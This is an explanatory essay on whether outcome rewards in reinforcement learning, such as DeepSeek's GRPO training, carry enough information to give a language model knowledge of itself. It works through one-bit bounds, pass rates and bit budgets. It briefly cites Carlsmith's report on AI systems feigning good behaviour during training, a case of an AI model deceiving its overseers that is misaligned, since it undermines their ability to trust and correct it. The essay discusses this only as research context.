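# Can sparse outcome rewards teach a language model about itself?

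## What is an outcome reward, and what would a model's knowledge of itself consist of?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions a numerical score, called a reward, and making the higher-scoring actions more frequent. Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a long first stage called pretraining, they learn to predict the next token of existing text, and developers use reinforcement learning after that. One common form uses tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as maths problems and programming exercises. This form is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to late 2024.

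An outcome reward is a single score that a model receives only when its attempt is over. The score is usually 1 if the answer extracted from the model's output matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines it. Some developers use finer grades, such as the proportion of software tests that a program passes. Even then, according to *PaperSearchQA* (2026), which trains models to search scientific papers, the reward depends only on the final output, and no person labels the steps in between. A reward that scores those steps is called a process reward. Whether outcome rewards can teach a model anything about itself, such as which problems it tends to get wrong, is disputed, and the answer depends on how the training works and on what "about itself" means.

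### One problem, sixteen attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a model to reason, includes this problem. For a number *a* greater than 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*.

DeepSeek's procedure begins by sampling sixteen rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning the model writes before its answer and the output of any tools it uses. The rollouts differ because the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software picks each one at random according to those probabilities. A policy is the model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities.

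An obvious way in is to square both sides twice, which leads to *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + *a*² − *a* = 0. This equation has four real roots and they add up to zero. Three of them are artefacts of the squaring, however, and fail in the original equation. A rollout that adds all four roots ends with 0, which is wrong. A rollout that tries each root in the original equation keeps only one, (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2, which is right. (If *a* is 3, that root is 1, and √(3 − √4) is indeed 1.)

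A checking program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A rollout together with its reward is an episode. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same work, stresses that the reasoning itself was not constrained, so a rollout that reaches the right formula by accident gets the same reward as a careful one. DeepSeek also added a second reward for placing the reasoning between the proper markers, which we can ignore here.

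Suppose that four of the sixteen rollouts are right. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that rollout did than its fellows:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one rollout had been right, its advantage would have been about +3.9. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the problem contributes almost nothing to training. A problem's usefulness for training therefore depends on its pass rate, the probability that the current model succeeds at it, and problems far too easy or far too hard for the model are close to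 useless.

The next step is the policy gradient. For every token in a rollout, the training software works out which small changes to the model's parameters would make that token more likely in its context, and it applies those changes in proportion to the advantage. In symbols, the update follows the average over rollouts of

Σₜ *A* · ∇ log π(tokenₜ | everything before it)

where *A* is the advantage, π is the policy and ∇ marks the direction in which the parameters should move. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a rollout more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can go.

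The advantage *A* has no subscript *t* because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout fails because of a mistake in the eleventh line, the correct algebra in the first ten lines gets the same downward push as the mistake. An older method, PPO, can treat tokens differently because it trains a second network to estimate at each token how well the rollout will end. Wolfe observes in *REINFORCE*, a guide to these algorithms, that modeling the entire response as a single action is natural when there is one reward at the end.

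Outcome rewards teach useful steps mostly through averaging. Suppose all sixteen rollouts square both sides, but only the four right ones and two of the wrong ones test the roots in the original equation. The pushes on "square both sides" roughly cancel, since the advantages in a group sum to zero. The pushes on "test the roots" come to about 4 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or +5.8. The model therefore becomes more likely to test the roots, even though no one marked that step as the one that mattered.

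DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 updates, each using 512 rollouts across 32 questions. During training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to interrupt itself, although DeepSeek never rewarded interruptions specifically. *DeepSeek-R1* prints a rollout for the square-root problem in which the model reaches the quartic, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation.

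This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model generates the rollouts, rather than a person or another model. In practice it is slightly off-policy. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at once and split them into sixteen batches, so by the last batch the model had already changed somewhat from the version that produced them. GRPO remains in use, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it to train specialist models for separate domains before merging them by a different technique.

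### The contrast with pretraining

Pretraining scores the model's prediction of every token. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A passage of a thousand tokens therefore yields about a thousand corrections, each identifying the token the model should have favoured. An outcome reward marks a whole rollout as a success or a failure, without identifying the right token at any position. The update then depends on how the rollout's reward compares with those of the rest of its group.

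Pretraining and outcome rewards also differ greatly in quantity. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. The reinforcement learning run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in the worked example, used roughly 5.3 million rollouts (10,400 updates of 512 rollouts each), and each rollout received one verdict on correctness. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long at the start of that run and twice as long towards the end, so a single 1 or 0 might cover tens of thousands of tokens.

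These are two different models, and counting scores is a crude way to compare two kinds of training. A pretraining token often teaches little because the model can already nearly predict it. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model that can already do algebra, so it doesn't have to teach it. Still, the gap is wide enough to raise the question of what the rewards could specify.

### What there is for a model to know about itself

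A self-model is whatever in a model lets it predict or report its own behaviour, abilities or internal states. The term covers several kinds of knowledge, some much more extensive than others.

The smallest piece of self-knowledge is how often the model succeeds at a given type of task, a single number called the pass rate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured this knowledge by asking models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell the tasks they would solve from those they would not better than chance. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, with the chance of success set at 50%. Taking every contract would earn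 nothing on average, while perfect self-knowledge would earn fifty cents a contract. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, which reduced their earnings.

Even a single number, such as a model's chance of succeeding at a task, can be hard to learn if it changes during training. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training a model to judge its chances may alter the ability it is judging. Reinforcement learning on the task itself is meant to change that ability, so an estimate that was accurate early in a run will be out of date by the end.

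Knowing what one would output under a changed prompt involves far more facts, one for each possible prompt. These include whether the model would still test its roots if the question came with a misleading hint, was in French, or required a one-line answer. A short general description of the model's habits may cover many of them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises two relevant findings. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, although nobody had trained it to describe itself.

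Self-knowledge also includes knowledge of internal states, meaning what the network is computing at a given moment, such as whether it has settled on an answer before its written reasoning reaches one. A model can report correctly on itself without introspection, which here means having some direct access to the fact in question rather than inferring it from training data or from its own outputs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an example. Inside one model, the mechanism that registers whether a name is familiar appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. Such a model can answer "do I know this person?" using a dedicated circuit, without examining its own attempt at recall.

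One test for introspection is whether an outsider can predict facts about a model as well as the model itself can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own answers and each other's were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This may be partly because Qwen knew more of the answers, so the researchers repeated the test with the answers hidden, and again found little sign of private knowledge. This seems to conflict with the result of Binder and colleagues, but the two studies asked about different things. Whether an answer is correct depends largely on the question, which any capable model can assess, while what a model will do depends more on the model itself. So a model could have a very good idea of its own pass rates without introspection.

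The last kind of self-knowledge is knowing which system one is. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes general information about the world, including how machine learning works, from self-locating information, which places the model within that world, such as what sort of model it is, which laboratory is training it, and on what reward signal. Pretraining text is full of general information about language models, but Carlsmith is less sure how much a model can learn from it about its own situation, or whether having a concept of itself would help a model predict the next token.

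Self-location also takes more than knowing the right facts. Suppose a model's training data included the remark that the newest model from a certain laboratory is bad at long multiplication and should use a calculator. If the model being trained is that newest model, it might answer a quiz question about the remark perfectly and still multiply by hand. It would have self-knowledge only in the thin sense of knowing facts about a system that happens to be itself. It has located itself only when the fact changes what it does. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which would say that it was GPT-4 but might only have memorised the line. He is wary, though, of dismissing such a claim as memorised when a model uses it coherently across many situations.

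### Why on-policy training might favour a self-model

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) observes that a model never encounters the consequences of its own outputs during pretraining, so it has no incentive to represent them. In an on-policy rollout, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, and a model that can anticipate its own continuations can plan around them. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) had argued earlier that closing this loop between acting and perceiving would increase self-awareness. It compares the model to a person watching dozens of security-camera feeds, who can find out which figure is theirs by waving a hand. Rewards add a second pressure, because success depends on choosing a method that this particular model can carry out. The square-root problem has a shorter solution, which sets *y* = √(*a*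 + *x*) and finds that *y* = *x* + 1. A model that tends to botch quartics will earn more reward if it uses this solution. Similarly, Carlsmith's imagined robot butler must understand its own capabilities to judge which tasks it can take on. A self-model still might not form, because the policy gradient could simply make the substitution more likely. The model would then act as if it knew its weakness without representing it. Carlsmith also counts coding, which is common in training with outcome rewards, among the tasks for which awareness of one's situation seems less clearly necessary. Self-knowledge could also come from training that is not on-policy, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models showed some recognition of their own text after training on examples they had not written.

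The objection is that an outcome reward carries too little information to teach a model much about itself. Success or failure gives at most about one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, however long the rollout. A detailed self-model would take far more than that to specify, so if a model has one after such training, most of it must have come from somewhere else.

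## How many bits can one episode deliver?

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit about the correct answer, and usually less. The proof uses entropy and mutual information, two quantities from information theory, and relies on an assumption that fails for some kinds of training.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. When an event of probability *p* happens, its surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits, which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads and 3 bits for an event with one chance in eight. The entropy of an uncertain quantity *X* is the average surprise of learning its value:

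H(*X*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · log₂(1/*p*(*x*))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, since nearly every toss is heads. DeepSeek tracked its model's progress on AIME competition problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For someone who thinks all thousand are equally likely, the answer has an entropy of log₂ 1000, or about 9.97 bits.

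Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*)

Here H(*X* | *Y*) is the entropy left in *X* once you know *Y*. For example, learning whether an AIME answer is odd or even halves the candidates and so removes exactly 1 bit, while learning the date of the exam removes none.

To apply this to reinforcement learning, we have to choose the unknown quantity. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats the whole environment as a random variable, whose randomness represents the designer's uncertainty about it. In its simplest example, the environment is a set of biased coins. The agent chooses which coin to toss, and each toss is evidence about the biases. For a language model training on problems with checkable answers, the natural unknown is the correct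 answer.

### The one-bit bound

Call the correct answer *S*, the rollout τ and the reward *r*. The update *g* is the change that the training software makes to the model's weights after seeing τ and *r*. The bound depends on this assumption:

*Given the current weights, the rollout is independent of S.*

The model samples its rollout from its own probabilities, and no information from the answer key enters during sampling. The weights may already contain a good deal of information about *S* from pretraining or earlier rewards, but the bound counts only what a new episode adds. The following proof holds the weights fixed.

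1. The software computes *g* from τ and *r*, and no computation can create information about *S* that its inputs lacked. So I(*g*; *S*) ≤ I(τ, *r*; *S*). This is the data-processing inequality.
2. The information in the episode splits into what the rollout carries about *S* and what the reward adds for someone who has already read the rollout: I(τ, *r*; *S*) = I(τ; *S*) + I(*r*; *S* | τ).
3. By the independence assumption, I(τ; *S*) is zero.
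4. By the definition of mutual information, I(*r*; *S* | τ) = H(*r* | τ) − H(*r* | τ, *S*). Anyone who has both the rollout and the correct answer can work out the reward, so H(*r* | τ, *S*) is zero.

This leaves I(*g*; *S*) ≤ H(*r* | τ), and a reward with two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit. If the checker sometimes makes random mistakes, the episode carries less information. Finer grades raise the limit. A program scored by how many of ten tests it passes has eleven possible scores, which allows up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

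The proof also holds when *S* is something other than a number, such as a hidden set of software tests or the format that the checker accepts for the final line. An episode with a binary reward delivers at most one bit about all of these combined.

The independence assumption is reasonable for a model that works through a maths problem unaided, but it fails for many agents. An agent that runs a project's tests halfway through its rollout reads error messages that depend on *S*, and one that searches the web may find the answer. The rollout can then contain thousands of bits about *S* before any reward arrives, and the one-bit limit covers only what the reward adds. The assumption also concerns facts outside the model. If the unknown were the model's own behaviour, a rollout would be evidence about it even without a reward.

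Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a maths question already determines its answer. The entropy of the answer given the question is therefore zero, and a reader with unlimited time to calculate would learn nothing from any reward. This makes the proof interesting only for a learner that can't do the whole calculation. For such a learner, the relevant quantity is usable information, which is the information a given limited predictor can extract. Computation can increase usable information, so a model can get better at a problem by making better use of what it already has, without any new bits from the reward.

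The same researchers tested an extreme case by giving out rewards at random. They proved that a coin-toss reward carries zero bits about which responses are correct. Yet one checkpoint of the open model OLMo 2, saved early in the second stage of its training, started at 13.5% on a set of arithmetic problems and gained 26.8 percentage points on average. The effect was erratic, with four of the eight runs producing the gain and average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from that stage. Even so, the gain shows that the bound on what rewards can convey about the right answers does not limit how far a model's performance can move.

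### How the pass rate changes the figure

One bit is the best case. Before the model has written anything, the uncertainty about its reward depends on the pass rate *p*, through the same formula as for a biased coin:

h(*p*) = *p* · log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) · log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
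| 0.25 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The last row describes a model that guesses blindly at an AIME answer. A correct guess gives the model 9.97 bits because it identifies one answer out of 1,000, but a wrong guess leaves 999 candidates and gives almost no information. Since the model is wrong 999 times in 1,000, it gains an average of 0.011 bits per episode and needs nearly ninety episodes to gain one bit. A very easy problem, with a pass rate of 0.999, also yields an average of 0.011 bits.

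A reward that confirms a rare success therefore provides much more than one bit of information. The bound still holds because it limits the average over successes and failures. GRPO roughly accounts for the extra information by giving rarer successes larger advantages.

Even the averages in the table are upper bounds. The bound is H(*r* | τ), the uncertainty about the reward that remains after reading the rollout, and the rollout often makes the reward clear. If a model runs out of tokens before giving an answer, for example, the rollout already shows that the reward will be 0, so receiving the 0 adds no information. A model that could judge its own attempts perfectly would learn nothing about its answers from a checker's marks.

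### Groups of rollouts

GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each problem. When a problem has one correct final answer, the binary rewards in a group constrain each other. If *K* rollouts end in *M* distinct answers, either one of those answers is correct or none is, so only *M* + 1 patterns of reward are possible and the group carries at most log₂(*M* + 1) bits. For sixteen rollouts, the limit is log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, compared with sixteen bits if the rewards were independent.

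In the earlier square-root problem, four of the sixteen rollouts are right. If the other twelve all add up the four roots and answer 0, there are two distinct answers, and the group carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If all sixteen rollouts had given different answers, the maximum would have been log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. Groups usually carry less than even this maximum. For example, sixteen different blind guesses at an AIME answer carry about 0.18 bits in total, because they will probably all be wrong.

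GRPO also wastes some of the available information. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the chance that a group of *N* rollouts produces any gradient as 1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the pass rate. For sixteen rollouts, this is 99% at a pass rate of 0.25, but 15% at 0.01 and 1.6% at 0.001. Sixteen failures rule out some answers, but GRPO doesn't use that information because every advantage in the group is zero.

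A group of *K* rollouts can deliver up to *K* bits if their rewards are independent. Sixteen rollouts on sixteen unrelated problems, each with a pass rate of 0.5, could deliver sixteen bits. So could sixteen different programs written for one task, if each had an even chance of passing the hidden tests, independently of the others. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this higher count. It calculates the relevant information as *K* times the entropy of a single reward, which is at most *K* bits per problem. This is a valid upper bound for any task with binary rewards, but a loose one for problems with a single answer.

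### The comparison with supervised learning

Supervised learning, which includes pretraining and later training on demonstrations, trains a model to reproduce text that someone else has supplied. In *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, John Schulman writes that supervised learning provides O(number of tokens) bits per episode, so the information grows in proportion to the length of the text, while policy gradient methods provide O(1), an amount that doesn't grow with length. For episodes of thousands of tokens, the article estimates that supervised learning provides roughly 1,000 times more information per token. The company's later article, *On-Policy Distillation*, likewise describes reinforcement learning as teaching a fixed number of bits per episode, regardless of the number of tokens.

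Schulman counted one bit for each rollout. By that count, training on about 10,000 problems from the mathematics dataset MATH, with 32 rollouts each, supplies 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million episodes behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero supply 5.3 million. He used these totals to predict that LoRA, which trains a small added set of parameters and leaves the original weights fixed, would be enough for reinforcement learning. But each MATH problem supplies at most log₂ 33 bits across its 32 rollouts, so the MATH run could have supplied only about 50,000 bits. The same correction lowers the DeepSeek figure to about 1.4 million.

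For comparison, Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much information each token offers in pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if the model knows only how common each token is. Once pretraining is well under way, the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each one offers about 3 bits. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. The match is suggestive, but it shows only that the model had room to store that much, and Ord was surprised that the two figures were so close.

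Ord estimates the information per token in reinforcement learning from the length of rollouts. DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. With more than 10,000 tokens per episode, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest software tasks that models could do in 2025, he guesses that each attempt takes a million output tokens, so the model gets less than one bit per million tokens. These rates are about 30,000 and 3 million times lower than 3 bits per token. The true disadvantage is even larger, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), because generating a token takes more computing resources than processing an existing one.

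Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a higher limit doesn't guarantee that a model learns more. A reward recorded as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits in theory, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also notes that some bits are worth more than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the count of bits and bases its whole reply on this last point, arguing that the few bits from rewards all concern the task, while most of the bits from pretraining don't.

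### Length or rarity?

If most of the bits in a demonstration are unrelated to the task, then comparing a reward's O(1) bits with a demonstration's O(tokens) bits compares information about different things. At 3 bits per token, a demonstration of 1,000 tokens contains 3,000 bits, but these specify the text, including its word choice, variable names and order of steps. Morris and colleagues note that nothing in a demonstration shows the model which of these features matter, so training treats every token as equally informative. A reward carries no bits about wording, so a fair comparison would count only what a demonstration conveys about what succeeds.

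Let α be the chance that a random rollout from the current model succeeds, and let the demonstration be a random draw from the successful rollouts. If the model would ordinarily write this particular rollout with probability *q*, then its probability among successful rollouts alone is *q*/α. Restricting attention to successes makes it 1/α times as likely, and the logarithm of that ratio is the information gained:

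log₂(*q*/α) − log₂ *q* = log₂(1/α)

The length of a demonstration doesn't affect how much information it provides about success. If the model succeeds one time in four, a demonstration provides 2 bits, whether it is ten lines or ten pages long.

A reward of 1 provides the same number of bits at the same pass rate, as the table shows. But every demonstration is a success, whereas reinforcement learning gets one only when the model happens to succeed. At a pass rate of 0.5, a demonstration and an average episode each provide 1 bit. At 0.001, a demonstration provides 9.97 bits and an average episode provides 0.011 bits, a ratio of nearly 900. A large gap therefore remains after the correction, but it comes from the rarity of success, not the number of tokens.

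*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with the argument that pretraining must raise the pass rate to a useful level before reinforcement learning can do much. An untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens has a one in 100,000 chance of picking the right one. Showing it the right token supplies 16.6 bits, while marking its guess right or wrong supplies about 0.0002. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computing, training from scratch with rewards alone would spend most of its computing where rewards provide almost no information. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. When the pass rate is high, it may be more natural to count tenfold cuts in the error rate, and on that scale the range where rewards are informative looks much wider.

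When a question has one correct answer, the two formulas can mislead at high pass rates, where h(*p*) is larger than log₂(1/*p*) and rewards seem to carry more information than demonstrations. Suppose a model gives four candidate answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaged over which candidate is correct, seeing the answer is worth 1.36 bits, and marking a guess sampled from the model is worth 0.76. At a pass rate of 0.7, the formulas instead give 0.51 bits for the answer and 0.88 for the reward, but the 0.51 applies only if the favourite turns out to be correct. The mark can never carry more information than the answer, because the checker derives the mark from the answer. A reward can be worth more than a demonstration when a task has many acceptable outputs. If nine programs in ten would pass, one more example of a passing program is worth little, and an unexpected failure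 can be worth more.

A small experiment shows how much rare success slows learning. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a simple neural network had to memorise one value out of *N*. When it saw the value directly, it needed 2 episodes regardless of *N*. With a binary reward, it needed 19 episodes for *N* = 10, 129 for *N* = 100 and 599 for *N* = 500. The write-up attributes the gap at *N* = 100 to an episode delivering 6.6 bits when the value is shown and 1 bit when only a reward is given, but that difference is far too small to explain a ratio of about 65. A blind guess among a hundred values carries only 0.08 bits, so 6.6 bits would take about eighty guesses, which is much closer to the 129 episodes observed. We can infer little about language models from this experiment, since only 3 of 120 runs with one converged.

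Demonstrations are subject to the same bound if they come from the model itself. Developers sometimes sample many rollouts, keep the successful ones, and train on those with the ordinary next-token loss. It takes 1/α rollouts on average to find a success, so this method gains α · log₂(1/α) bits per rollout, which is never more than about 0.53. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that it works less well than policy gradients and calls this puzzling, because a loss on every token should supply far more information. The bit count largely explains the result, since the model wrote all those tokens itself and the only new information about the right answer came from the rewards used to choose which rollouts to keep. Policy gradients use the same rewards and also learn from the failures.

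Length can still matter indirectly, by making success rarer. Suppose a solution needs a hundred steps and the model gets each one right independently. With a 99% chance per step, it succeeds on 37% of attempts, and a demonstration provides 1.4 bits. With a 90% chance per step, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. A demonstration then provides 15 bits and an average episode about 0.0004. In this example, log₂(1/α) grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in Schulman's O(tokens). *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related result for outcome rewards: in the worst case, any training method may need exponentially more reward queries as sequences get longer before it improves much on its starting model. Checking each token as the model writes it can remove this exponential growth.

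Real rollouts needn't resemble that worst case, because a long chain of reasoning may contain repeated checks that catch mistakes as well as many chances to make them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems rose as its rollouts grew longer, so the extra length was not making success rarer. The extra tokens reduced the number of bits per token but not the number per episode.

A policy gradient carries no more information about *S* than the reward supplies, so its size doesn't show that an episode delivers O(tokens) bits. The gradient has an entry for each of the model's billions of parameters and sums a contribution from every token in the rollout. But for a single rollout and a fixed baseline, the update is (*r* − baseline) · ∇ log π(τ), and the software can compute ∇ log π(τ) before the checker runs. The yes-or-no reward *r* then selects one of only two possible updates. For a group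 with *M* distinct answers, there are at most *M* + 1 possible updates. The entries do contain a great deal of information about the model, since they describe how to make it more or less likely to write the same rollout again.

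## Why might that be too few bits to build a detailed self-model?

The full objection to self-models learned from outcome rewards has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A detailed self-model takes many bits to specify.
2. Outcome rewards supply few bits.
3. Most of the bits they supply concern the task and not the model.
4. So outcome rewards cannot have specified a detailed self-model, and a model that has one must have got most of it elsewhere.

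The limit of one bit per episode supports the claim that rewards supply few bits, but the people who popularized it were writing about capabilities. Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked what it meant for future AI progress. Dwarkesh Patel used it to argue that pretraining has to come first. John Schulman, writing for Thinking Machines, used it to predict how few parameters a model would need to learn maths from rewards. To extend their argument to self-knowledge, the objection needs two further claims, one about how large a self-model is and one about what the rewards carry information about.

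Schulman's prediction held up on maths problems, where training a LoRA adapter with about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the Llama model it was attached to. So the change that outcome rewards make to a model can be small. But an adapter of that size, stored at 16 bits per parameter, can hold 48 million bits, and a self-model might need far fewer. The tighter limit is how much information the rewards provide, and whether that is enough depends on what the self-model has to contain.

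### A budget for a self-model

A modest self-model might be a table of the model's success rates on 1,000 types of task, such as definite integrals, database queries and chess puzzles. If each rate is rounded to one of 16 levels, storing it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the table takes 4,000 bits.

Filling in the table takes many more episodes than that. If a model makes *N* independent attempts at a type of task, the standard error of its estimated success rate (roughly, the typical size of the mistake) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the true rate. The error is largest when *p* is 0.5, and 100 attempts then reduce it to 0.05. At 100 attempts per type, the table takes 100,000 episodes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million, 53 times as many.

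A 4-bit entry takes so many episodes because most of the information in a reward is not about the success rate. Suppose every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The rewards from 100 attempts then carry about 75 bits, but only about 2.7 of them concern the rate, so even 100 attempts fall short of the full 4 bits, and the table would often list a neighbouring level instead of the correct one. The other 72 bits record which attempts succeeded. They help a model improve at the task by showing which answers and methods worked, but they don't improve its estimate of how often it succeeds. This is good evidence for the third premise, at least for self-knowledge of this kind.

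The training software doesn't keep such a table either. The group average in GRPO estimates the model's pass rate on a problem, but the software uses it only to calculate advantages. The update doesn't train the model to state that estimate. An ideal record-keeper could fill in the table from 100,000 episodes, but a model trained only to solve the problems would presumably need more.

The attempts also have to be independent, but GRPO samples them in groups of sixteen on the same problem. In the extreme case, where the model always solves some problems and never solves others, sixteen attempts at one problem give no more information about that type of task than one would. The table would then take 1.6 million episodes, which is still less than a third of DeepSeek's run.

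The table also stays accurate long enough to be useful. A hundred thousand episodes make up about 195 of DeepSeek's updates. The model's accuracy on AIME problems rose by 62 percentage points over 10,400 updates, an average of about 1.2 points per 195 updates. That is well below the standard error of 5 points, although progress on any one type of task may be much more sudden.

So the objection fails for a self-model of this size, but it is much stronger for one that also covers changes to the prompt. Suppose each of the 1,000 types of task can come with any of 1,000 prompt conditions, such as a misleading hint, a question in French or a demand for a one-line answer. The table now has a million cells and takes 4 million bits to store. If learning about one cell gives the model no information about any other, filling in the table to the same accuracy takes 100 million episodes, about nineteen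 times as many as in DeepSeek's whole run.

If the 5.3 million episodes were spread evenly over a million cells, each cell would get about five, and its estimated success rate would have a standard error of up to 0.22. In practice, at least two-thirds of the cells would get no episodes, because the run had 32 questions in each update and so included at most 332,800 different prompts. Better use of the rewards wouldn't close the gap, because their information about success rates is limited to the number of successes in each group of sixteen. Over the whole run, those counts could have carried at most about 1.4 million bits, compared with the 4 million in the table.

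The assumption that results in one cell provide no evidence about the others is very strong, though. Suppose each condition changes the success rate by the same amount on every type of task, so that a misleading hint, for example, always lowers it by ten percentage points. The model then needs only about 2,000 numbers, one for each type and one for each condition, and every episode is evidence about two of them. About 200,000 episodes would be enough to predict the success rate in any of the million cells with a standard error of 0.05, including cells the model had never tried.

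| Self-model | Numbers to learn | Bits to store | Episodes needed | Compared with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 types of task | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 1/53 of the run |
| A million cells, with the same effect of each condition on every type | about 2,000 | about 8,000 | 200,000 | 1/27 of the run |
| A million cells, all unrelated | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 19 runs |

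Learning the same million facts can therefore take 200,000 episodes or 100 million, depending on how the facts are related and whether the model's learning picks up the relation. A real model presumably falls somewhere in between. Some cells may be exceptions to the general pattern. For instance, a misleading hint may do no harm on a problem where the model can easily check its answer. If one cell in a hundred is an exception, listing them takes about 81,000 bits, and their values take another 40,000. The list takes few bits to store, but compiling it takes many episodes because the model has to try a cell to find out whether it is an exception.

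These figures apply only to success rates, which are easy to count. Nobody has a comparable way to count what a model would need to know about its internal states, so it is hard to say whether that kind of self-knowledge takes many bits or few.

### Breadth and depth

In his article, Ord also asks how reinforcement learning can work so well if it provides so little information. His best guess is that the shortage limits how far learning spreads, so a model can become extremely good at the tasks it trains on but learns much less about everything else.

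Ord's main examples come from Google DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems. The company had hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would learn others more easily, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn the next. Its Go program was better than any human at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. In pretraining, by contrast, models learned thousands of unplanned subjects for every one the developers had in mind, including fashion advice and the politics of the Ming dynasty. He expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

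If he is right, the model's self-knowledge is likely to be limited. A model trained on competition maths might learn a good deal about which methods it can carry out on those problems, because its reward depends on that. It would learn little about how well it translates poetry. Even within maths, it is rewarded for solving the problem, not for predicting whether it will succeed.

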